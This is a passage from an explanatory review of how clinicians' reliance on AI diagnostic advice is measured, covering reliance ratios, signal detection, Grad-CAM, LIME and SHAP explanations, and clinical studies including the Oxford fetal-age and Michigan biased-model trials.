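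Ten of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* use roughly the same measure of reliance, counting how often people's final answers match correct advice and how often they match incorrect advice. This method counts coincidental agreement as reliance. For example, if a tool is right for 80 patients and wrong for 20, a clinician who never opens it might still give the same answer as the tool for 60 of the 80 and ten of the 20. That clinician would be scored as following 75% of the correct advice and over-relying on half of the incorrect advice.

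Schemmer and colleagues solve this problem by counting only the cases in which the person and the AI first disagree and one of them is right. They define two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's correct answer, out of all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps a correct answer, out of all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong.

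Two clinicians can have the same accuracy but different ratios. Suppose that, for each of them, the tool and the clinician's initial diagnosis are both correct for 60 patients, only the tool is correct for 20, and only the clinician is correct for 10. A cautious clinician switches to the tool's correct answer for 12 of the 20 (60%) and resists its wrong answer for 8 of the 10 (80%). A more accepting clinician switches for 16 of the 20 (80%) and resists for 4 of the 10 (40%). Both end up with 80 correct diagnoses. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss that the cautious clinician needs to accept more good advice and the accepting one needs to catch more of the tool's errors.

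Explanations can raise one ratio and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw examples with the advice switched to correct advice more often than those who saw only feature scores. But they also resisted wrong advice less often than participants who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 percentage points.

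The ratios exclude cases where the clinician initially agreed with the tool, so they miss shared errors, including the ten patients whom both misdiagnose. Schemmer and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the AI relied on it. This is reasonable for measuring reliance, but a hospital that used only these ratios would miss half of the tool's errors in the example. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that includes every combination of first decision, advice and final decision, and labels each as beneficial or detrimental.

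### Sensitivity and bias

A person can do well on one ratio simply by accepting nearly everything or rejecting nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart (sensitivity) from the general tendency to answer one way (bias). Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice. The formulas use *h* and *f* from the earlier calculation, the shares of correct and incorrect contrary advice that a person accepts:

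sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

bias *c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A person who accepts good and bad advice at the same rate has a *d′* of zero. A person with a positive *c* tends to reject advice, and one with a negative *c* tends to accept it.

For the cautious clinician, *h* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.2, which gives a *d′* of 1.09 and a *c* of 0.29. For the accepting clinician, *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.6, which gives a *d′* of 0.59 and a *c* of −0.55. The cautious clinician is better at telling good advice from bad but accepts the tool's advice too rarely, given that the tool is right in two-thirds of these disagreements. With the same sensitivity and the best possible bias, the cautious clinician would reach about 82 correct diagnoses. The accepting clinician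 would gain only about half a diagnosis from a change of bias and would need to get better at spotting errors to gain more.

The same calculation changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice, and half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Without explanations, people switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time. They therefore accepted 28.1% of wrong advice, almost the same share as for correct advice, which means they hardly distinguished the two (*d′* is about 0.04) and rejected most advice of either kind. This undermines the researchers' view that the 71.9% figure is a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

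With explanations, participants switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and resisted wrong advice 69.5% of the time, so *d′* rises to about 0.23. The improvement is small, and the increase in switching was only just statistically significant. Average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 out of 7, so a questionnaire would not have shown whatever effect there was.

Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the average rates of accepting advice give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, which means participants were weak at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and markedly reluctant to accept advice. The effects of explanations on these two measures showed no clear overall pattern.

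A change in bias alone can raise a reliance score, so researchers need to check whether an improvement reflects better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they increased adherence to correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts. According to the paper, the gain should not be read as evidence that participants had learned to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

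### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Sensitivity and bias don't show how many patients each weakness affects, which would be more useful to a hospital. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information about each case and always picks the answer more likely to be right. Their baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it, which gives 80 correct diagnoses in the example. Their benchmark is the number the ideal decision-maker gets right by choosing case by case. This would be 90 if the details of each case always revealed who was right.

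They then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to accept the same number of contrary recommendations as the real person. The difference between this result and the benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting too much or too little advice. The rest of the real person's shortfall is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

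| | Cautious clinician | Accepting clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary advice accepted | 14 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Correct diagnoses | 80 | 80 |
| Best possible result at that rate of acceptance | 84 | 88 |
| Reliance loss | 6 | 2 |
| Discrimination loss | 4 | 8 |

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is ten diagnoses here, to compare experiments. Most of the cautious clinician's loss comes from accepting too little advice. The accepting clinician loses four times as much through poor discrimination as through the amount of advice accepted.

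A benchmark of 90 is optimistic because, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, people can't detect errors that follow no pattern. If nothing about the cases distinguished the tool's errors from its correct answers, the best policy would be to accept all its advice, and the benchmark would fall to 80.

In that situation, the usual definitions can suggest over-reliance when the clinician relies on the AI too little. Suppose a clinician who cannot tell which recommendations are correct accepts 22 of the 30 contrary ones at random. On average, this clinician accepts 73% of the wrong ones, which looks like severe over-reliance, and rejects only 27% of the correct ones. The clinician makes about 77 correct diagnoses but would make 80 by accepting every recommendation. Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in published experiments. People did worse than the AI alone, which suggests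 that they relied on it too little, but researchers attributed most of the loss to over-reliance.

The framework depends on a good estimate of how much the available information reveals about who is right. Researchers can calculate this when they know how the cases arose and have many decisions, but a hospital with a few dozen cases would be mostly guessing.

### The Oxford study of fetal age

Nicolson and colleagues at the University of Oxford applied many of these measures to one group of ten clinicians. Seven of them scanned pregnant women daily, and four had at least ten years' experience. All ten judged fetal age by eye from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads, without the measurements and growth chart that sonographers normally use.

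Participants made their estimates in three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw its explanation as well in the third. They rated their confidence in every estimate and answered questions about trust after the second and third stages.

The model is a prototype network. It compares 49 patches of the image with stored patches from its training images, called prototypes, and scores their similarity. It then weights these scores to choose one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Nicolson and colleagues started with 65 prototypes and removed the weaker connections until 34 prototypes remained. They showed clinicians the four that contributed most to each estimate, with heatmaps marking the matching regions, and explained them with the phrase "this looks like that." On average, these four accounted for 78.5%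 of the model's score for the chosen range.

These explanations show part of the model's actual calculation, which is an advantage over explanations constructed afterwards. But the model measures similarity between its internal representations of the patches, so a sonographer may see no resemblance between patches it scores as similar. One participant complained that the box sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead, in images that didn't match the position of the test image.

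The researchers had trained the model on scans of healthy women in eight countries, but they took the 65 study images from a different group that included women at high risk of poor fetal growth. The model's average error was 7.7 days across that group and 9.4 days on the study images, which happened to be harder than usual.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
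| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |

The model's estimate brought most of the benefit. Adding the explanation produced a statistically significant change in only one measure in the table, confidence, which rose by 0.06 of a point. By then the participants were seeing the images for the third time, which may have made them more confident anyway. The answers about trust, if anything, got worse. Clinicians also became less comfortable with using machine learning for this task in their own practice, with average agreement falling from 4.30 before the study to 3.50 after.

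Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if clinicians moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own first estimate, and did not when it wasn't. The score depends only on the direction of the move, so a sonographer who shifts by one day towards a much better estimate scores the same as one who adopts it. A clinician who always moved towards the model would get a score equal to the share of images on which the model's estimate was better than their own. The model's average error was less than half the clinicians', so that share may well have been higher than 69.2%.

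#### Ten clinicians, ten responses

The averages hide large differences between clinicians. With explanations, six became more accurate and four became less accurate. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. This clinician wrote that seeing which area the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Another clinician's error fell by the same amount, although their agreement rose only from 29% to 37%. Two clinicians agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so the explanations could change their answers very little.

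The explanations made one clinician's estimates worse. This participant had agreed with the model 97% of the time, but said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing its predictions. Their agreement fell to 69% and their average error rose by 4.4 days. They had stopped using a good model because its explanations seemed poor, a response that would have protected patients if the model had been bad.

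Nicolson and colleagues found that age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict which clinicians benefited. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more (a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error), which the researchers take as a sign that participants knew when explanations were helping them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they tested 47 factors and only three passed the usual 5% threshold, when about two would pass by chance if all were unrelated. Nicolson and colleagues also cite a prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, in which clinicians' ratings of how useful explanations were did not correlate with the explanations' influence on their decisions.

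The study is also too small to show whether explanations help on average, so its non-significant result is not proof that they don't work. The mean improvement across the ten clinicians was 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7. If other clinicians vary as much as these ten, a study would need around 80 of them to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement of 1.4 days.

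The study has two problems that more participants would not fix. All ten clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement. People's judgements also vary from day to day, so some of the movement that the study counts as reliance may be ordinary variation. Measuring that variation would require a control group that estimated the same images twice without advice, and the study had none. Error dropped so much after clinicians saw the model's estimate that practice or chance is unlikely to explain all of the drop, but either could easily explain a difference of 1.4 days.

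### Planted errors and artificial cases

The Oxford researchers used a real model and did not plant errors. Many others plant them because few clinicians will work through enough cases in an experiment to meet many real ones. If a tool is wrong for 2% of patients, a clinician has to work through 500 cases to meet ten errors. Schemmer and colleagues had an AI model that was 86% accurate, but chose 16 reviews so that the model was right on eight and wrong on eight.

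The error rate chosen for the tool can determine which behaviour looks better. Suppose an experimenter gives the cautious and the accepting clinician 30 disagreements each, with the tool right in 15 and wrong in 15. If both behave as before, the cautious clinician gets 21 right and the accepting one 18. If the tool is instead right in 25 and wrong in 5, the cautious clinician gets 19 right and the accepting one 22. Any explanation that makes people more sceptical will therefore look better in an experiment with many planted errors, even if it would do harm with a tool that is usually right.

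The same problem affects Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion that people under-relied on the AI. On the 16 chosen reviews, the AI was right half the time and participants working alone were right about 55% of the time. Accepting advice more often would not have helped them unless they also got better at telling good advice from bad. People may also behave differently when errors are frequent, so the ratios from such an experiment may not apply to a tool that seldom fails.

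Besides balancing errors, experimenters often make each answer correct equally often. Half of the hotel reviews were fake, for example, whereas nearly everyone screened for cancer is healthy. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how such imbalance affects appropriate reliance and interacts with base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common a condition is. Clinicians who judge advice well when half of their patients are ill may do worse when only one in a hundred is.

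Written cases and mock-up software remove other parts of clinical work. In the chemotherapy experiment by Naiseh and colleagues, medical professionals confirmed or rejected prescriptions in a simulated web tool that resembled their usual software. Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, considers this close to operating a real system but lists its trust measure as self-reported. Even in a realistic simulation, participants can't examine the patient or order another test, and their mistakes harm nobody. Some will take less care than they would at work, while others will take more because they expect the researchers to have included mistakes.

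The larger samples, and so the more precise estimates of reliance, come mainly from people who are not clinicians, often doing tasks unrelated to medicine. Twenty of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used laypeople or other novices, with an average of about 309 participants, and seven simulated the AI. The healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed used working models and mostly people with medical training, but averaged 34.5 participants. Of the 41 that were purely quantitative, 21 had 16 or fewer participants.

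## Heatmaps and feature scores as explanations

An explanation can help clinicians reject wrong advice only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. Whether heatmaps and feature scores do so depends partly on how software calculates them. Three especially common methods are gradient heatmaps, LIME and SHAP, which are all forms of feature attribution.

### How software makes a gradient heatmap

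A neural network that classifies images first turns the picture into many small grids, called feature maps. Each map has high values where the network has detected a certain pattern, such as an edge or a texture. The network then combines the maps into a score for each possible diagnosis. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used method that works backwards from one of these scores:

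1. Choose a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and take the network's score for it.
2. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map.
4. At each position in the grid, multiply each map's value by its weight and add up the results.
5. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

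Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At one position the maps have values of 4 and 5, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the heatmap highlights that region. At another position the values are 1 and 5, so the total is −0.5, which is set to zero. The second region counts against pneumonia, but on the heatmap it looks the same as a region that had no influence.

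The grid is also coarse, measuring 14 by 14 cells for two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide. Such a heatmap can show whether the network responded to the top or bottom of a lung, but not whether it responded to a rib or the lung tissue behind it.

### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Their medical illustration is a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The software gets there by experiment:

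1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as symptoms, words in a note or patches of an image.
2. Create thousands of variations by removing parts at random, for example by greying out some patches.
3. Run the model on every variation and record its predictions.
4. Give more weight to the variations that are most like the original.
5. Fit a simple formula that adds up a score for each part present, using only a few parts, so that it reproduces the model's predictions as closely as possible.

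LIME's explanation consists of the scores in a formula *g*, which LIME selects to minimise *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the model *f* on cases near the patient's, *π* defines "near", and *Ω* penalises formulas with too many parts.

The result is an approximation and can be a poor one. If the model's predictions change sharply among patients similar to this one, no simple sum will reproduce them. Because the variations are random, two runs for the same patient can also give different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty that fitting the formula introduces. The choice of parts also limits what the scores can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". Greying out patches can't reveal the role of the sepia tint, because it covers the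 whole picture. The same would be true of an X-ray model that responded to the overall exposure of the image.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and this patient's prediction among the patient's features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory, where the Shapley value shares out a payoff among players who earned it together. The score for feature *i* is

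*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of features, and the sum covers every group *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of features in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given only the values of those features. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature *i* joins the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the *M* features in which exactly that group comes before *i*.

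Suppose a model predicts sepsis risk from two features, and a patient has both high lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) and low blood pressure.

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| High lactate only | 30% |
| Low blood pressure only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

Two features can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half. Lactate adds 20 percentage points if it comes first (from 10 to 30) and 40 if it comes second (from 20 to 60), so its score is the average, 30. Blood pressure adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is 20. The starting 10% plus 30 and 20 gives the predicted 60%.

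Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum, only this rule has three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Lundberg and Lee call the first property "local accuracy". The name could mislead a clinician, because if the patient with a predicted risk of 60% turns out not to have sepsis, the scores are still 30 and 20, and they still add up.

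The number of groups doubles with each added feature, so a model with 20 features has over a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) classes the exact calculation as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of features grows. Software therefore approximates the scores, often by assuming that features are independent, which they seldom are in patients. Creatinine and urea, two blood markers of kidney function, usually rise together, but under this assumption the software combines one patient's high creatinine with ordinary urea values from other patients. The training data may contain no such combinations, yet the model's outputs for them affect the scores.

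### Why the scores are not probabilities

All three methods use only the model and its inputs, not the patient's true diagnosis, so they would give the same result whether the prediction was right or wrong. Estimating the chance that a prediction is right requires comparing many earlier predictions with the actual diagnoses.

SHAP scores are easy to misread because they can come in percentage points. The 30 points for lactate measure how far lactate moved the prediction. They don't show that the prediction is 30% or 60% likely to be correct. A Grad-CAM heatmap may also fail to show how probable a diagnosis is, because Grad-CAM uses the score for that diagnosis before the network turns its scores into probabilities. Suppose a network chooses between pneumonia and heart failure, and scores pneumonia at 4. If heart failure scores 0, the probability of pneumonia is 98%, but if heart failure also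 scores 4, it is 50%. The pneumonia heatmap could look the same in both cases. Software also commonly rescales the colours so that the strongest region in every image is red, however weak the evidence.

### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers can test faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what drove the output, without involving clinicians. One test is to cover part of an image and see how far the model's score drops. If a heatmap is faithful, covering the highlighted regions should lower the score most. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM gave maps very similar to those from covering patches one at a time, with much less computation. A weakness of the test is that an X-ray with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data.

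In another test, reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's internal settings with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change a great deal. Grad-CAM maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the layers nearest the output were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any information about diagnoses.

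Selvaraju and colleagues built Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of Grad-CAM, by multiplying the coarse heatmap by a fine-grained one. In their own experiments, it helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. The fine detail seems to come largely from the image, so a clinician should not take sharpness as a sign that the map is faithful to the model.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a heatmap depends on the model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a bad model is useful only if the clinician recognises that the model's reasoning is bad.

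### When two methods disagree

Explanation methods often rank features differently for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. This can happen even when two methods both work perfectly, because they measure different things. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 6 points for each unit of lactate and by 0.5 points for each year of age. A patient is 84 and has a lactate of 3, compared with averages of 60 and 2. A method that scores features by the change in risk per unit ranks lactate first, but one that scores them by how much they raise this patient's risk above the average patient's ranks age first, because age adds 12 points and lactate adds 6.

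| Feature | Effect of one more unit | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 6 | 6 × (3 − 2) = 6 |
| Age | 0.5 | 0.5 × (84 − 60) = 12 |

A gradient-based method ranks lactate first because a small change in lactate would move the prediction most. SHAP ranks age first because age accounts for more of the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. A clinician who sees only "most important factor: age" can't tell which of these two meanings of "important" applies.

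Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports how seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care responded when two explanation methods disagreed. They looked at a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient will trigger an early-warning alarm. For one patient, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but none of the second method's three factors did. For another patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

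The conflicts did not trouble the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 indicated that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said they would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and work out what was wrong with the patient. This makes sense for an alert, because clinicians respond by examining the patient whichever factor the explanation ranks first. The conflicts would matter more if clinicians chose the treatment based on those factors.

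The study can't show whether conflicting explanations help clinicians catch errors, because Rahman's team deliberately chose cases in which the prediction was correct. The team also judged explanations partly by whether they named the vital sign that set off the alarm. That measures how plausible an explanation is, which can differ from how faithful it is to the model. A model that predicts an alarm hours in advance may have relied on something other than that vital sign, so the explanation that looked wrong could have been the faithful one. Twelve clinicians linked trust to whether it matched their own thinking, so they would probably have preferred the plausible explanation even then.

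### The Michigan trial of biased models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, that directly tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause.

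Participants' baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Six other cases came with a model's ratings for the three diagnoses, and the ninth came with a colleague's advice instead. In three of the six AI cases, the model was reasonably accurate. In the other three, the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the ratings alone or with heatmaps.

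| | Ratings alone | Ratings with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

*Accuracy, with the change from baseline in percentage points.*

A clinician who recognised the bias and ignored the model would have returned to about 73%, a recovery of 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points (the table shows 2.2 because of rounding), which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). Heatmaps may have prevented a substantial part of the harm or none of it, but the trial makes it very unlikely that they prevented all of it.

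The biased heatmaps were easy to spot, at least for someone who knew what to look for. Those for the age-based pneumonia model highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, because bone density reveals age. In one example, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia even though the patient did not have it and the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs.

Jabbour's own account is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Here, the clinician has to notice that the colour follows the bones, even though ribs cross the lungs on an X-ray and the colours are blurred. The clinician then has to guess that the model is responding to bone density, infer that bone density indicates age, and decide that age is a bad reason. But older people do get pneumonia more often, so a clinician who got as far as age might well conclude that the model was sensibly taking it into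 account.

Clinicians also had little to compare the heatmaps with. They saw three from standard models and three from biased ones, and weren't told which were which. Someone who doesn't know what a normal heatmap looks like can easily attribute colour on the collarbone to a crude method. The pneumonia likelihood rating beside the heatmap was much easier to use because it needed no interpretation.

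A list of feature scores might have been more useful here. If the model had received age as a number, SHAP could have shown "age 84" at the top with a very large score, and the clinician could have skipped the first two steps, though not the last. Scores are most likely to expose a fault when the feature is plainly absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one such feature, a patient identification number that predicted the diagnosis in one dataset.

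### Brain scans, where annotations helped

Visual explanations did better in an experiment with brain scans. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 participants from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull. Each reviewed the same 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly on the harder scans that showed bleeding.

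*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 other physicians or trainees. The AI advice was right for 80% of the scans. When it was right and annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI. If a reader was already right 80% of the time, that increase would bring them to 88%. The comparison includes the benefit of the prediction, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added.

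Ignoring correct advice lowered performance more than following wrong advice did, probably in part because each participant received correct advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on only ten. Suppose a participant ignores 15% of the correct advice and follows 40% of the wrong advice. That participant misreads six scans by ignoring the AI and four by following it, even though errors are far more likely when the advice is wrong.

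Still, a usable tool should also be right far more often than wrong. *Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar result from a larger set of simulations, which covered over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart tracings. It found that AI advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and that ignoring good advice was both more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

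These findings are compatible with the Michigan trial, in which accuracy was highest when a standard model came with heatmaps. The benefit Gaube and colleagues report is greater acceptance of correct advice, whereas the Michigan heatmaps did not lead clinicians to reject wrong advice. The tasks also differ in what a reader can check. A mark on a head scan shows the reader where blood should be visible, so the reader can look for it there. Highlighted bones on a chest X-ray are evidence about the model, but looking at them cannot show whether the patient has pneumonia.

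Readers can check a mark on an image, but it may still be too persuasive. Physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray, according to *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a Radiological Society of North America press release about an experiment with bounding boxes.

### Conflicting results in breast imaging and skin disease

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) found that marking a tumour's location made diagnosis worse. The 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant in five stages of ten images each. They first worked alone, then with the AI's label, then with probabilities added, then with an outline of the suspected tumour, and finally with outlines at two levels of confidence. The AI was 81% accurate in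 the researchers' own testing.

Accuracy was about 74% with the label alone. It was 7.3 percentage points lower when the tool added the outline and 6.8 points lower with the two-level outlines. Both differences were statistically significant. Trust did not differ significantly between versions of the tool.

It isn't clear that the outlines caused it. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could have had the same effect. Clinicians agreed with the AI about as often with the first outline as with the label alone, so they weren't simply rejecting more advice. Either they agreed with it in the wrong cases or the AI did worse on those images. The study does show that extra detail doesn't guarantee better decisions, and clinicians took longer with the most detailed version.

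A study in Milan suggests the opposite. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations unaided, then with AI advice, then with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category of suspicion. When radiologists saw the shifted advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and in 17.8% with them.

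That benefit is much larger than the one in the Michigan trial, which may be partly because of how the Milan researchers created the errors. They changed the recommendation after the model had produced it. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it still reflected the model's original assessment, so a radiologist could notice that it didn't match the recommendation. A real error gives no such clue, because the same faulty calculation produces both the heatmap and the recommendation. The biased models in the Michigan trial produced errors in this more realistic way. Practice may also have contributed to the benefit in Milan, where there were six readers and the order of conditions was fixed.

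In a dermatology experiment published in August 2026, clinicians performed best when the AI gave its prediction without an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that researchers compared a prediction and its confidence figure with versions that added heatmaps, similar images or written explanations. People without medical training became more accurate with every kind of explanation, largely because they deferred to the AI. Clinicians were better than laypeople at resisting wrong advice.

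### What a clinician needs to know to spot a fault

Before using a heatmap as a warning, a clinician needs to know which diagnosis it explains, whether it hides evidence against that diagnosis, and whether the software rescales the colours for each image. The clinician also needs to know how often heatmaps look odd when the prediction is right, because an odd heatmap is hard to interpret without that figure.

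In the earlier example of 100 patients, the tool is right for 80 and wrong for 20. The clinician, working alone, is right for 60 of those 80 and 10 of those 20. Suppose the heatmap highlights an irrelevant region for 12 of the tool's 20 errors, and the clinician falls back on their own diagnosis whenever this happens.

| Odd heatmaps among the 80 correct predictions | Total patients with odd heatmaps | Correct if the clinician follows the tool | Correct if the clinician decides alone |
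|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 9 |

In the first row, the clinician gains nothing by heeding the warning. The heatmap is twice as likely to look odd when the tool is wrong as when it is right, but the tool is right so often that two-thirds of the odd heatmaps accompany correct predictions. In the second row, heeding the warning raises the number of correct diagnoses from 80 to 85. A clinician can't tell from a single heatmap which row applies, but the hospital could find out during local validation. Someone who doesn't know the correct diagnoses would label each heatmap as sensible or odd, and the hospital would compare those labels with the tool's errors.

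Some faults are much easier to find by reading several explanations than by reading one. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheism group. The word clearly had nothing to do with atheism, and the researchers could check how often it occurred in each group. They recommend reviewing explanations for a varied set of cases before deciding whether to trust a model.

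The age-based pneumonia model would probably have failed such a review. If a hospital's validation team had compared the heatmaps of 50 patients over 80 with those of 50 younger patients, they would have seen highlighted bones and high pneumonia ratings together in the older group. The clinicians in the trial had to find the same fault one patient at a time.

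## Similar cases, prototypes and counterfactuals as explanations

Clinicians in the Michigan trial had little to compare the biased heatmaps with. Similar cases and prototypes, by contrast, let clinicians compare the patient with other patients, and counterfactuals let them compare the patient's record with an altered version of it. Doctors already reason in both ways, such as when an X-ray reminds them of an earlier one or when they ask which test result would change their mind.

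### How software finds similar cases

On the way to a diagnosis, an image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Images that the model processes in similar ways get similar lists. Software can use this to look up earlier patients:

1. Calculate and store the embedding of every image in a library of patients with known diagnoses.
2. Calculate the embedding of the new patient's image.
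3. Measure the distance between the new embedding and each stored one.
4. Show the clinician the stored images at the smallest distances.

*Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) describes embeddings that retrieve similar-looking skin images and, with further training, images that also match on chosen measurements. The model's measure of similarity may still differ from a dermatologist's. Skin models can learn to associate rulers and surgical ink with melanoma, and a model that has done so may retrieve images because they contain a ruler, even if they show different diseases. If every retrieved image contains a ruler, a clinician has a fair chance of noticing the problem.

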